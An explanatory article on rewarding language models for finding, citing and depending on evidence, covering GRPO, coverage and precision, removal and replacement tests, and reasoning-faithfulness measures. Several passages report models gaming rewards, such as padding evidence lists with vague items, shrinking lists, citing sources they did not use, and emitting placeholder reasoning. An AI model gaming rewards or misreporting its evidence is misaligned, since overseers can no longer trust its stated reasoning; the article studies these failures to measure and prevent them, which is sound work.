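# Designing rewards that make language models use all the relevant evidence

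## How a reward trains a reasoning model, and what using evidence means

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is usually for a correct final answer. When a question comes with documents, such as a contract, a patient's file or fifty search results, a correct answer can get the full score even if it is based on only a fraction of their contents. Evidence rewards are extra scores for how the model finds, cites or uses evidence in the documents. Researchers tried many of these rewards in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small and mid-sized open models.

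In a training example from *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) split J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American* into 64 chunks and ask why the Mehrikans, the book's vanished Americans, died out despite a surprise naval victory over Europe. Four chunks are relevant to the answer. Chunk 3 reports violent changes of climate. Chunk 29 mentions the climate again, along with nervous diseases and a fall in population from ninety million to under twelve million. Chunk 59 traces the war to the Mehrikans' commercial greed, and chunk 61 describes the battle in which they sank the enemy fleet.

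Suppose a model finds chunk 29, stops there, and answers that climate and disease wiped the Mehrikans out. That covers most of the question, so a lenient grader would pass it, with the same result as for an answer that drew on all four chunks.

### From a score to a changed model

During training, the model answers the same question several times, choosing its words with some randomness so the responses differ. Each complete response, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. The reward is a number assigned to a rollout.

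Most of the work on evidence rewards turns these numbers into changes in the model with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and then used for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model samples a group of rollouts, 64 of them in the first case and 16 in the second. A scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then works out each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

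advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens of a rollout (the word pieces the model writes one at a time) more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small. The updated model then samples new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing time.

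If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it. The standard deviation, calculated with the number of rollouts as the divisor as in *ClawGym II* (2026), is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four rollouts had earned 1, or all four had earned 0, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens more often as training proceeds and the model gets whole groups right. DAPO, the variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

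For the Mehrikan question, the same calculation gives +1 to both the first and fourth rollouts if they are correct, even if the first used all four chunks and the fourth used only chunk 29. If the second rollout also found all four chunks but then garbled its conclusion, it gets −1. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *FIPO* (2026) points out, so the sentences that identified the right chunks become less likely along with the bad conclusion. Over thousands of questions, such accidents even out only to the extent that using more of the evidence makes a correct answer more likely. Where one chunk is usually enough, the training does not favour using all four.

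Suppose all four rollouts are correct, and each earns an evidence bonus proportional to how many of the four relevant chunks it used: one, one, two and four. The advantages change from all zero to −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The size of the bonus hardly matters here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In any group where the answers are all right or all wrong, a bonus of a hundredth of a point produces about the same advantages as a bonus of a full point, so giving the evidence reward a small weight does not always make its effect small.

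### Kinds of reward

An answer-only reward, also called an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek's accuracy reward for mathematics is the standard example. The model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a rule checks that answer against the known result.

A process reward scores the steps that lead to an answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards by timing. An outcome reward arrives once, after the last token, while a step-level reward arrives at the end of each reasoning step. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, have the model keep a running list of evidence, where it can add a passage, drop one, or link two. A second, frozen model measures how much each addition or deletion helps to predict the correct answer, and the action earns reward accordingly.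 A link earns reward if the two passages are more useful together than apart. Each action's advantage applies only to the tokens of that action, so a useful addition can be reinforced even when the rollout ends in a wrong answer.

Rewards can be generic or task-specific, regardless of when they arrive. A generic reward applies unchanged to many tasks. For example, DeepSeek's format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning between designated tags, works equally well for a geometry problem and a question about a contract. Correctness is also a generic reward wherever a reference answer exists. A task-specific reward includes a definition of relevant evidence. GEAR, the reward in *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), requires annotations that divide each document into key evidence and distractors. It rises as the wording of the model's reasoning overlaps more with the key evidence,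 and falls as it overlaps more with the distractors.

Rewards used in practice often combine these. The reward in *GRACE* (2026) is zero for a malformed output. Otherwise, it first checks whether the model was right to answer from the evidence at all, and only then compares the quoted evidence and the answer with reference texts.

DeepSeek scored its reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without doing what the designers wanted.

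### Five things that "using evidence" can mean

A model finds a passage when it identifies the passage as relevant. In the Mehrikan case, all 64 chunks are in the model's input from the start, so the model only has to select the relevant ones. To find a passage, a model with a search tool also has to retrieve it.

When a model cites evidence, it declares a source, such as "chunk 29", and a reader can confirm that chunk 29 exists. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace where a model's output came from, classes such self-reports as the weakest kind of record. Finding and citing are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Chen and colleagues have the model list chunk numbers before it answers, and they score that list, so what they reward as finding is, strictly, a sort of citing.

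A source supports a statement if it makes or implies that statement. Anyone can judge this by reading the two texts, without access to the model. Chunk 29, for example, supports the statement that the population fell below twelve million. If a sentence says that the Mehrikans lost the sea battle and cites chunk 61, the cited chunk is relevant but does not support the sentence.

Dependence concerns the model's behaviour. An answer depends on a piece of evidence if changing that evidence would change the answer or its probability. To test this, someone has to alter or remove the passage and run the model again, because reading alone is not enough. For example, Mitchell's novel may well have been in a model's training data. The model could then write the answer from memory, look for a chunk that fits, and cite chunk 29. The chunk would support the answer, but deleting it would not change the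 answer. Dependence can also occur without support. Wang and colleagues mention a false item in an agent's memory that causes an action but supports nothing.

Whether a passage is necessary for a model's answer is also a separate question from whether it is sufficient. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026), a paper on locating events in video, tests the two separately, and masks the frames that show the event to find out whether the model needed them. Chunks 3 and 29 both report the ruinous climate. If either is enough for that part of the answer, neither is necessary, and removing one at a time would wrongly suggest that the model had used neither.

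*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan asked a model with seven billion parameters who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The Ledger article was still available and fully supported the answer, while the altered summary supported it at most partly. Citations moved to the planted words for between 9% and 15% of the cited sentences on three datasets drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth drawn from web pages.

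In law, the gap is larger but harder to interpret. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, required seven open models to name the authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. When the researchers substituted an unrelated authority and kept the facts the same, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on questions from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in at most 21.7% on CaseHOLD, a test of matching US precedents to their holdings. An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, though. Two articles of a treaty can lead to the same result, and in CaseHOLD the researchers replaced only the precedent's name, leaving surrounding text from which a careful lawyer might reach the same holding. The figures show that naming an authority is poor evidence that a model depended on it, but they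 don't measure how often models ignore the law they cite.

The fifth aim is weighing, which means giving each piece of evidence the influence it deserves. A model can find, cite and depend on every relevant passage and still weigh them wrongly if it only counts them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that independent evidence can accumulate, while correlated evidence provides less new information. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) separates the number of records from the number of independent sources behind them. It does this claim by claim, because two articles may share one measurement but otherwise rest on separate work. If the speaker in chunk 29 took his account of the climate from the writer whom chunk 3 summarises, the two chunks count as one source on the climate, but chunk 29 may still be an independent source on the population.

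Rewarding one of the five does not necessarily produce the others. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same seven-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations strayed about as often as the base model's. The experiment could have detected a shift of about seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit is possible. Chen and colleagues did the reverse, rewarding a model only for picking the right chunks. It became good at picking them, but its answers on the training questions did not improve, and its score on a long-document benchmark rose at first and later slipped. *RFEval* (2026) also found that, in existing models, accuracy had almost no relation to whether a model's stated reasoning governed its answer.

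### Coverage and precision

Two fractions are the main measures of finding and citing. Both compare the passages a response picks out with a reference list of the relevant ones.

coverage = relevant passages picked out / all relevant passages

precision = relevant passages picked out / all passages picked out

Papers often call coverage "recall". The fractions below are for the Mehrikan question, whose reference list contains chunks 3, 29, 59 and 61.

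| Chunks the response cites | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 29, 59, 61 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 3, 29, 59, 61 and four irrelevant ones | 4/4 = 100% | 4/8 = 50% |
| all 64 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/64 = 6% |

The model that stopped at chunk 29 has perfect precision, so it would earn the maximum reward if only precision counted. A model could likewise maximize a reward for coverage alone by citing the whole book. Chen and colleagues therefore reward an F-score, which combines precision and coverage in a single number. Gao and Marttinen report coverage, which they call evidence sufficiency, and the share of kept passages that are distractors, which is one minus precision.

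Both fractions depend on the reference list being correct. A large language model wrote the Mehrikan question and also decided which chunks were necessary to answer it. Chen and colleagues explain the example by deriving the answer from chunks 29, 59 and 61, without chunk 3, the fourth chunk on the list. If they are right, a response that cites only those three has all the evidence it needs but still gets a coverage of 75%.

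## Measuring how much of the evidence a model uses

Most tests of how much evidence a model uses measure dependence. A tester changes the documents, runs the model again, and checks whether its output changes. Running these tests before and after training shows whether the reward changed the model's use of evidence or only the way it writes about evidence. Some training methods also reward the model based on how it responds to such changes.

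### Removing one passage, or every copy of a fact

The simplest test is leave-one-out: delete one passage and see how much less likely the model's response becomes. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the score of a passage as

score = log p(response | question, all passages) − log p(response | question, all passages but this one)

If deleting a passage cuts the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage's score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score of zero means the response is just as likely without the passage. Scoring the 64 chunks of the Mehrikan novel would take 65 runs, one with the full input and one for each deletion. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose number of runs depends on the desired accuracy, not the length of the input. The method assumes that the model's output responds to deletions in a suitably stable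 way, and the paper tests it only on a small retrieval task.

The formula can give misleading results for reasoning models because it keeps the response fixed, and the response may include reasoning that quotes chunk 29. If the tester deletes chunk 29 but leaves the quotation, the final answer stays probable because the model can still read the evidence in its own reasoning. The tester should either score the reasoning and the answer together or have the model write a new response from the reduced documents. New responses vary by chance, so the second option takes several samples per question.

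A large score shows that the response depended on the passage, given everything else in the input. A score near zero could mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage contains the same fact, or that the model already knows the answer.

Duplicates are common enough to affect these measurements. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked 154 questions about long illustrated documents and found that 19.5% had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the passages that the benchmark lists as evidence. Often a sentence repeated a number from a chart. For the questions with copies, they first hid only the listed evidence and then hid every copy. Across four models, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step, but only 20% to 53% did after the second. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct without the listed evidence but became wrong when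 every copy was hidden. Hiding random areas of the same size changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the page does not explain the result. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

Testing whether an answer depends on a fact therefore requires removing every copy of the fact, because removing one copy shows only whether that copy was necessary. Neither test shows which copy the model read. The tester must also find the copies first, and masking every block that contains the same number or phrase hides many blocks that aren't copies. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, only 27% of the extra blocks masked this way were real copies. Having a model check each candidate raised that share to 61%, and masking the blocks it confirmed still had 78% of the effect of masking the copies listed by the annotators.

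The same method works on patient records, where a tester can mask the findings that a model cites for a diagnosis.

### When either of two reports is enough

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge reopened. A council report and a newspaper report both give the date, and the model can't answer correctly without at least one of them. Let v be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. With both reports, v is 1, and it stays 1 if either report is removed. Leave-one-out therefore gives each report a score of zero, even though removing both would reduce v to 0.

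The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this. To compute it, we add the items one at a time, record how much each one raises v, and average each item's contribution over all possible orders. Here there are two orders. In both, the first report raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the council report and the newspaper each have a Shapley value of one half.

| | v with neither | v with one | v with both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
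|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either report is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the second row, one report gives the day and the other gives the month. The Shapley values are the same as before, so they show that both reports carry information but not whether the reports duplicate or complete each other. To tell which, a tester needs the raw values of v with each report alone and with both.

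*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem in training data. If two copyright owners hold nearly identical works, neither could receive a royalty under leave-one-out, even if the model relied heavily on the material. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about representations inside a network.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because they need v for every combination of items, which means 16 combinations for four passages and about 18 quintillion for 64. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats exact calculation as feasible only for a small number of documents. *ContextCite* (2024) gives an estimate with less computation. It removes random groups of passages, 32 groups in its main experiments, and fits a simple linear model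 that predicts the probability of the response from which passages were present. It also splits credit among duplicates. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on documents with copies, the listed passage scored about a third as much as a passage without copies, while all the copies together scored about as much as one passage without copies. Adding up the scores for each fact will therefore mislead a tester less often than ranking single passages.

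No kind of removal works well when the model can already answer from memory. If it can give the date of the reopening without either report, v is 1 in every cell of the table and both reports get a Shapley value of zero. The opposite mistake is also possible. A rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) classes every passage as covered by the model's own knowledge if no leave-one-out score is above zero. Applied to the first row of the table, this rule would wrongly attribute the answer about the bridge to the model's own knowledge.

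### Replacing a fact with a contrary one

Replacement separates memory from reading more directly. Change the date in both reports, ask again, and see which date comes back.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and ran the model again. They counted a claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Leave-one-out scores separated the two groups poorly on the same claims, at 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas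 changing the value makes the model choose between the old value and the new one.

The measured rates depend heavily on which parts of a passage are edited and how large the change is. The first edits changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A small, plausible change is a fairer test, because rejecting a wildly wrong date isn't the same as ignoring the evidence.

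Stronger models may also notice the edit. In about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value, stated the true one, and objected that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passage, which seems right, since the model plainly read it. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. A scorer that searches only for the true value or only for the false one would misjudge these answers.

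Replacement shows how a model behaves when its documents contradict its memory, which is not quite how it behaves when they agree. The method also works only when the answer contains something that can be replaced. About 70% of the answers to short factual questions contained a suitable number, but only 16.5% of the answers in a set of long explanations did.

Running the model without documents is a useful companion test, although it shows only what the model knows. The seven-billion-parameter model could produce the value without them for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those.

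### Moving evidence within the input

A model may use a passage at the end of the input but overlook the same passage in the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares accuracy at the two positions on mathematical reasoning with filler text. MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy was 12 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end with 8,000 tokens of context, 24 points lower with 32,000, and 88 points lower with 64,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no drop at any of these lengths. Every model did well when the passage was at the end, so a test that always puts it there would not have revealed the problem.

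Training data can change how much a document's position affects whether a model finds it. *LongCrafter* (2026) places the relevant document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th among 20. Models trained on its data found the document almost every time, while the success rate of a Qwen model trained on another dataset fell to about 40% as the document moved later. *Mixing Matters* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy at every position, keeping the irrelevant documents the same, and comparing results question by question. It also recommends trying more than one prompt layout, because the layout can change how accuracy varies with position as much as the choice of model family does.

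These experiments show whether a passage's location affects how a model uses it, but not whether the model combines passages. A model that reliably finds one document out of twenty may still stop after the first of four relevant ones. For questions like the Mehrikan one, the tester should also vary the distance between the relevant chunks. Position can also distort the results of other tests. Khan and Bhuyan note that because they always put their misleading words at the end of a passage, they can't separate any effect of position from the effect of the words.

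### Counting citations

Counting citations is the cheapest test, since it needs no second run. Its value depends on what goes in the denominator. The coverage defined earlier divides by a reference list of relevant passages. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, use the same word for something else:

coverage = evidence items cited in the reasoning / evidence items the model listed

Zhang and Stadie train models to predict past events, such as share returns or court rulings, using only information from before a cutoff date. The model writes a numbered list of dated facts from memory, then reasoning that cites them by number, then a prediction. The reward penalizes facts from after the cutoff. The first version of the reward did not include coverage, which fell from 88% to 53% within 50 training steps as the model filled its list with vague, safely dated items. Zhang and Stadie then multiplied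 the reward for a good prediction by coverage, with a floor of 20%. In the final version, their smaller model's coverage rose from 94.6% to 99.3% on share returns and from 83.0% to 91.2% on athletes' salaries.

This measure catches evidence that a model lists but doesn't use. But because the model writes the list, leaving out a relevant fact doesn't lower the score, and a model that lists one fact and cites it scores 100%. In a later version of the reward, the lists shrank from 7–9 items to 3–5. Coverage could not reveal this, so Zhang and Stadie added a separate penalty for lists of fewer than eight items.

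Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the facts are true. In one example about energy companies, the trained model gave Marathon Petroleum's revenue for the third quarter of 2019 as $25.8 billion, and the untrained baseline gave $23.1 billion. At least one figure is wrong, but either would count as evidence once cited. The trained model cited all ten of its items, for a coverage of 100%, but its ranking of the five companies had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true one. A competing method had a coverage of 43% and a correlation of 0.80. One case during the 2020 market crash is little evidence of either method's skill, but it shows that a model can have full coverage and still predict poorly.

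A reference list solves the problem of the missing fact, provided that it includes duplicates. When Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems on a citation benchmark, 29% of the passages that the systems had supposedly missed were duplicates of passages they had cited. One fine-tuned model moved from 20th place to 4th. But even with a complete list, a citation doesn't prove that a claim depends on the cited passage. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

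### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A reasoning model may use the evidence in its written reasoning and then answer on some other basis, so the link between its reasoning and its answer also needs testing. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for this.

Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, cuts the reasoning short and forces the model to answer. Let T be the number of tokens in the reasoning, p(k) the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, and p(T) its probability after all of them. Then

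CIR = average over k = 1 to T of JS(p(k), p(T))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token onwards, every term is zero and so is CIR: the model had settled on its answer before it reasoned. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, the terms in the first half are each 0.53 (using logarithms to base 2) and CIR is about 0.27.

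Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, tests whether another reader could follow the reasoning. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then works out the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning plus the question. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The measure is lenient because reasoning can score 1 with steps missing.

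Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can mark. The tasks include small sudokus, matrix rotations and geometry problems. They used GRPO and rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, instead of any reasoning.

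The likely explanation is that the model didn't need to reason. Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same tasks with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, scoring 5 points higher on average. The model trained to reason scored 18 points higher on tasks where either measure had ended above that level. On difficult competition mathematics, rewarding only the answer raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. So rewarding only the answer can produce reasoning that matters, mainly when the task requires it.

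Two remedies helped. The first was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. The researchers tried this on eight tasks where both measures had previously ended near zero.

| Examples imitated | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
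| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy was to add one of the measures to the reward, making it either correctness + α × SR or correctness + β × CIR. Setting the weight to 1 worked best in both cases. To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten points in the reasoning rather than at every token. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also calculated a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. This stricter score rose too, which removed most of the concern. They repeated the CIR experiment with three more random seeds and got similar accuracy, but they didn't repeat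 the SR experiment because the second model required too much computation.

Neither measure shows that the reasoning is sound. In one sample response to a puzzle about swapping digits in a short binary string, a model trained with the CIR reward fills two lists with unexplained three-digit numbers and concludes that 557 swaps are needed.

More importantly for evidence rewards, both measures assess reliance on the reasoning text as a whole, not on each piece of evidence. The puzzles come with no documents. On the Mehrikan question, a model could quote chunk 29, reason from it carefully, and score well on both CIR and SR without using the other three chunks. The measures should therefore be used in addition to removal and replacement tests.

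### A test protocol

Every intervention needs a control, because editing an input can change the output for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. They had chosen the passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like a strong effect without that baseline.

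Measuring the effect of training also requires a control. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested had been trained further than their base model, on retrieval data and with reinforcement learning. Comparing them with the base model therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the retrieval data or of further training in general. The following steps account for both problems.

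1. Set aside questions that the model won't see in training. For each one, list the facts that the answer needs and every passage that states each fact. Decide now how large a change would count as success.
2. Sample several responses to each question with all the documents, and several with none.
3. Remove each relevant passage, then every copy of each fact. As a control, remove the same amount of irrelevant text. An answer that survives the loss of one copy is not a failure.
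4. Change each fact to a plausible alternative wherever it appears, including titles. As a control, make a similar change to a fact that doesn't bear on the answer.
5. Move the relevant passages to the beginning, middle and end, and closer together or further apart, with the other passages unchanged.
6. Calculate the coverage and precision of the citations against the list from step 1, and give credit for copies.
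7. Train at least three models with the evidence reward and three with the answer-only reward, each with a different random seed but the same starting model, data and number of steps. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on all six.
8. For each model, subtract the effect of the control edits from the effect of the real ones, and compare the result with the baseline. Count the evidence reward as a success if it beats the answer-only reward by more than the seeds differ among themselves, and if accuracy with all the documents has not fallen.

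## When a reward for correct answers is not enough

An evidence reward has costs. Someone has to define the relevant evidence, and the model gains a new score to game. An answer-only reward is cheaper and sometimes teaches a model to use its evidence anyway. Whether it does so depends mainly on one difference:

D = P(correct answer | the model uses the passage) − P(correct answer | the model doesn't use it)

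Training on correct answers makes the model more likely to use the passage if D is positive and less likely if D is negative. If D is zero, it does neither. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same difference for models that can call image tools. When only the answer is scored, a call increases the expected reward by as much as it raises the chance of a correct answer.

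A positive D may still be too small for the model to learn from. Chen and colleagues argue that this is usually true of long documents, and that training that rewards only correct answers therefore stalls.

### How the learning signal vanishes

In their analysis, the model first selects some passages and then answers. They assume that the average answer reward depends only on which of the essential passages the model has selected:

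average answer reward = μ₀ + f(essential passages selected)

Here μ₀ is what the model earns without any essential passage, through luck or other evidence. The function f starts at zero and never falls when the model adds a passage. Each passage also has a logit, an adjustable number that sets the probability p of selecting it. Training raises the logit in proportion to the gradient, which is how fast the average reward grows as the logit increases. By Proposition 1,

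gradient = p(1 − p) × (average f with the passage − average f without it)

The bracketed term is D again, measured in reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if the model selects every essential passage and 0 otherwise, and the model selects each one independently with probability 0.2. Selecting a passage then changes the reward only if the model also selects all the others. With three essential passages, that happens with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and the gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.0064. With five, the probability is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and the gradient is 0.000256, which is 25 times smaller.

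Adding a reward of α for each essential passage the model selects, as in Proposition 2, contributes α × p(1 − p) to the gradient, whatever else the model has selected. If α is 1/n, so that a full set of n passages earns 1, the extra gradient is 0.053 with three passages, about 8 times the answer reward's gradient, and 0.032 with five, about 125 times.

These averages don't show how rare the useful rollouts are. The model selects a full set of three passages in 0.8% of rollouts and a full set of five in 0.032%. Chen and colleagues sample eight rollouts per question. If the model never succeeds without the full set, 94% of these groups contain no correct answer with three passages, and 99.7% contain none with five, so every advantage in those groups is zero. The proof for GRPO leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. That division helps a little, because it gives a lone correct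 rollout among eight an advantage of +2.65.

### Where the assumption fails

The proof of the general bound on this gradient requires the model to select passages independently. Suppose it selects all three passages in 20% of rollouts and none in the rest. The bound is then 0.032, but the true gradient is 0.16, equal to the gradient from an evidence reward of 1/3 per passage. Selection may come close to this all-or-nothing pattern when passages are side by side or share a name, but it probably doesn't for the four chunks of the Mehrikan novel, which are scattered among 64.

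The bigger question is whether the answer really needs every passage. The table applies the formula to other cases, still with independent selection.

| What a correct answer takes | p | Gradient with 3 passages | Gradient with 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the passages | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.000256 |
| All the passages, or a lucky guess among four options | 0.2 | 0.0048 | 0.000192 |
| Each passage adds 1/n to the chance of success | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
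| Any one passage | 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| Any one passage | 0.8 | 0.0064 | 0.000256 |
| All the passages | 0.8 | 0.102 | 0.066 |

An evidence reward of 1/n per passage adds either 0.053 or 0.032 in each row, so it makes a large difference in some rows and a modest one in others.

When any one passage is enough to answer the question, a reward for correct answers works well at first, but its effect fades as the model improves. A model that selects each of three passages 80% of the time has at least one of them in 99% of rollouts, and in those rollouts finding the others doesn't change the answer. With a lenient grader, any one passage is enough for the Mehrikan question.

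Guessing barely changes the average gradient in the table, but it adds noise. With four options, about two rollouts in eight are right by luck, and training reinforces whichever passages those two selected. Answering from memory is a bigger problem. If the model can answer correctly 90% of the time without any passage, the gradient with three passages falls from 0.0064 to 0.00064.

The last row shows that the problem depends on the starting model as well as on the question. A model that already selects each passage 80% of the time gets a strong signal from correct answers even when the question requires all five.

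In Chen and colleagues' training runs, coverage under the answer-only reward soon stopped rising, which fits the theory. Two features of the set-up weaken this evidence. The researchers removed questions that the model could already answer well, so the remaining set suits the assumption better than ordinary data would. The model can also see the whole document when it answers, so it can use chunks that it never listed, and the measured coverage may understate how much evidence it used.

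### Correct numbers with the wrong rows

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses two puzzles in which every correct answer has exactly one correct justification. In the scheduling puzzle, the model gets a timetable and picks the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In the subsequence puzzle, it gets a column of numbers and picks the longest set of rows, in order, whose values keep rising. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the correct rows are 3, 4 and 5. The model reports both the rows and how many there are.

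The row list resembles a list of cited evidence and the count resembles a final answer, although the puzzles involve no documents. A model can get the count right without finding the rows. In the example, it could do this by noticing that the last three numbers rise.

Alam and Rastogi trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on puzzles whose lengths did not appear in the training set. For each puzzle, they sampled 256 responses and took the most common count and the most common row list.

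| Puzzle | Reward in training | Correct count | Correct rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | No training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling | Count only | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling | Exact row list | 74% | 72% |
| Scheduling | Partial credit for rows | 75% | 71% |
| Subsequence | Count only | 58% | 8% |
| Subsequence | Exact row list | 63% | 42% |
| Subsequence | Partial credit for rows | 70% | 40% |

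Partial credit here means the share of the list that is correct from the beginning, with a small penalty for a list of the wrong length.

On scheduling, rewarding only the count also greatly improved the rows. On the subsequence puzzle, the same reward made the count right in most cases, but the rows were still wrong in more than nine out of ten. The model also stopped writing out any reasoning after a few updates. A small bonus for following the required format restored the length of the responses but not the quality of the rows. Nearly all of these longer responses contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer.

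To find out what the model was doing instead, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict its counts from simple features of the numbers, such as the longest unbroken rise or the result of a greedy search. The features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's counts and 74% of it after training on counts. They conclude that the training strengthened heuristics. The regression alone can't establish that, because some of the features closely approximate the correct count and would also predict the counts of a model that solved every puzzle properly. The features explained even more of the variation, 78% and 84%, for the two models rewarded for rows, which found far more of the correct rows. The gap between 58% and 8% is better evidence that training on counts strengthened heuristics.

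On the subsequence puzzle, rewarding the model for listing the right rows made correct row lists about five times as common and also improved the counts. The counts improved partly because, once the model has the right rows, it only has to count them. It is harder to get an answer from the right chunks of a novel, which may be why, when Chen and colleagues rewarded only the choice of chunks, their model got better at choosing them but not at answering.

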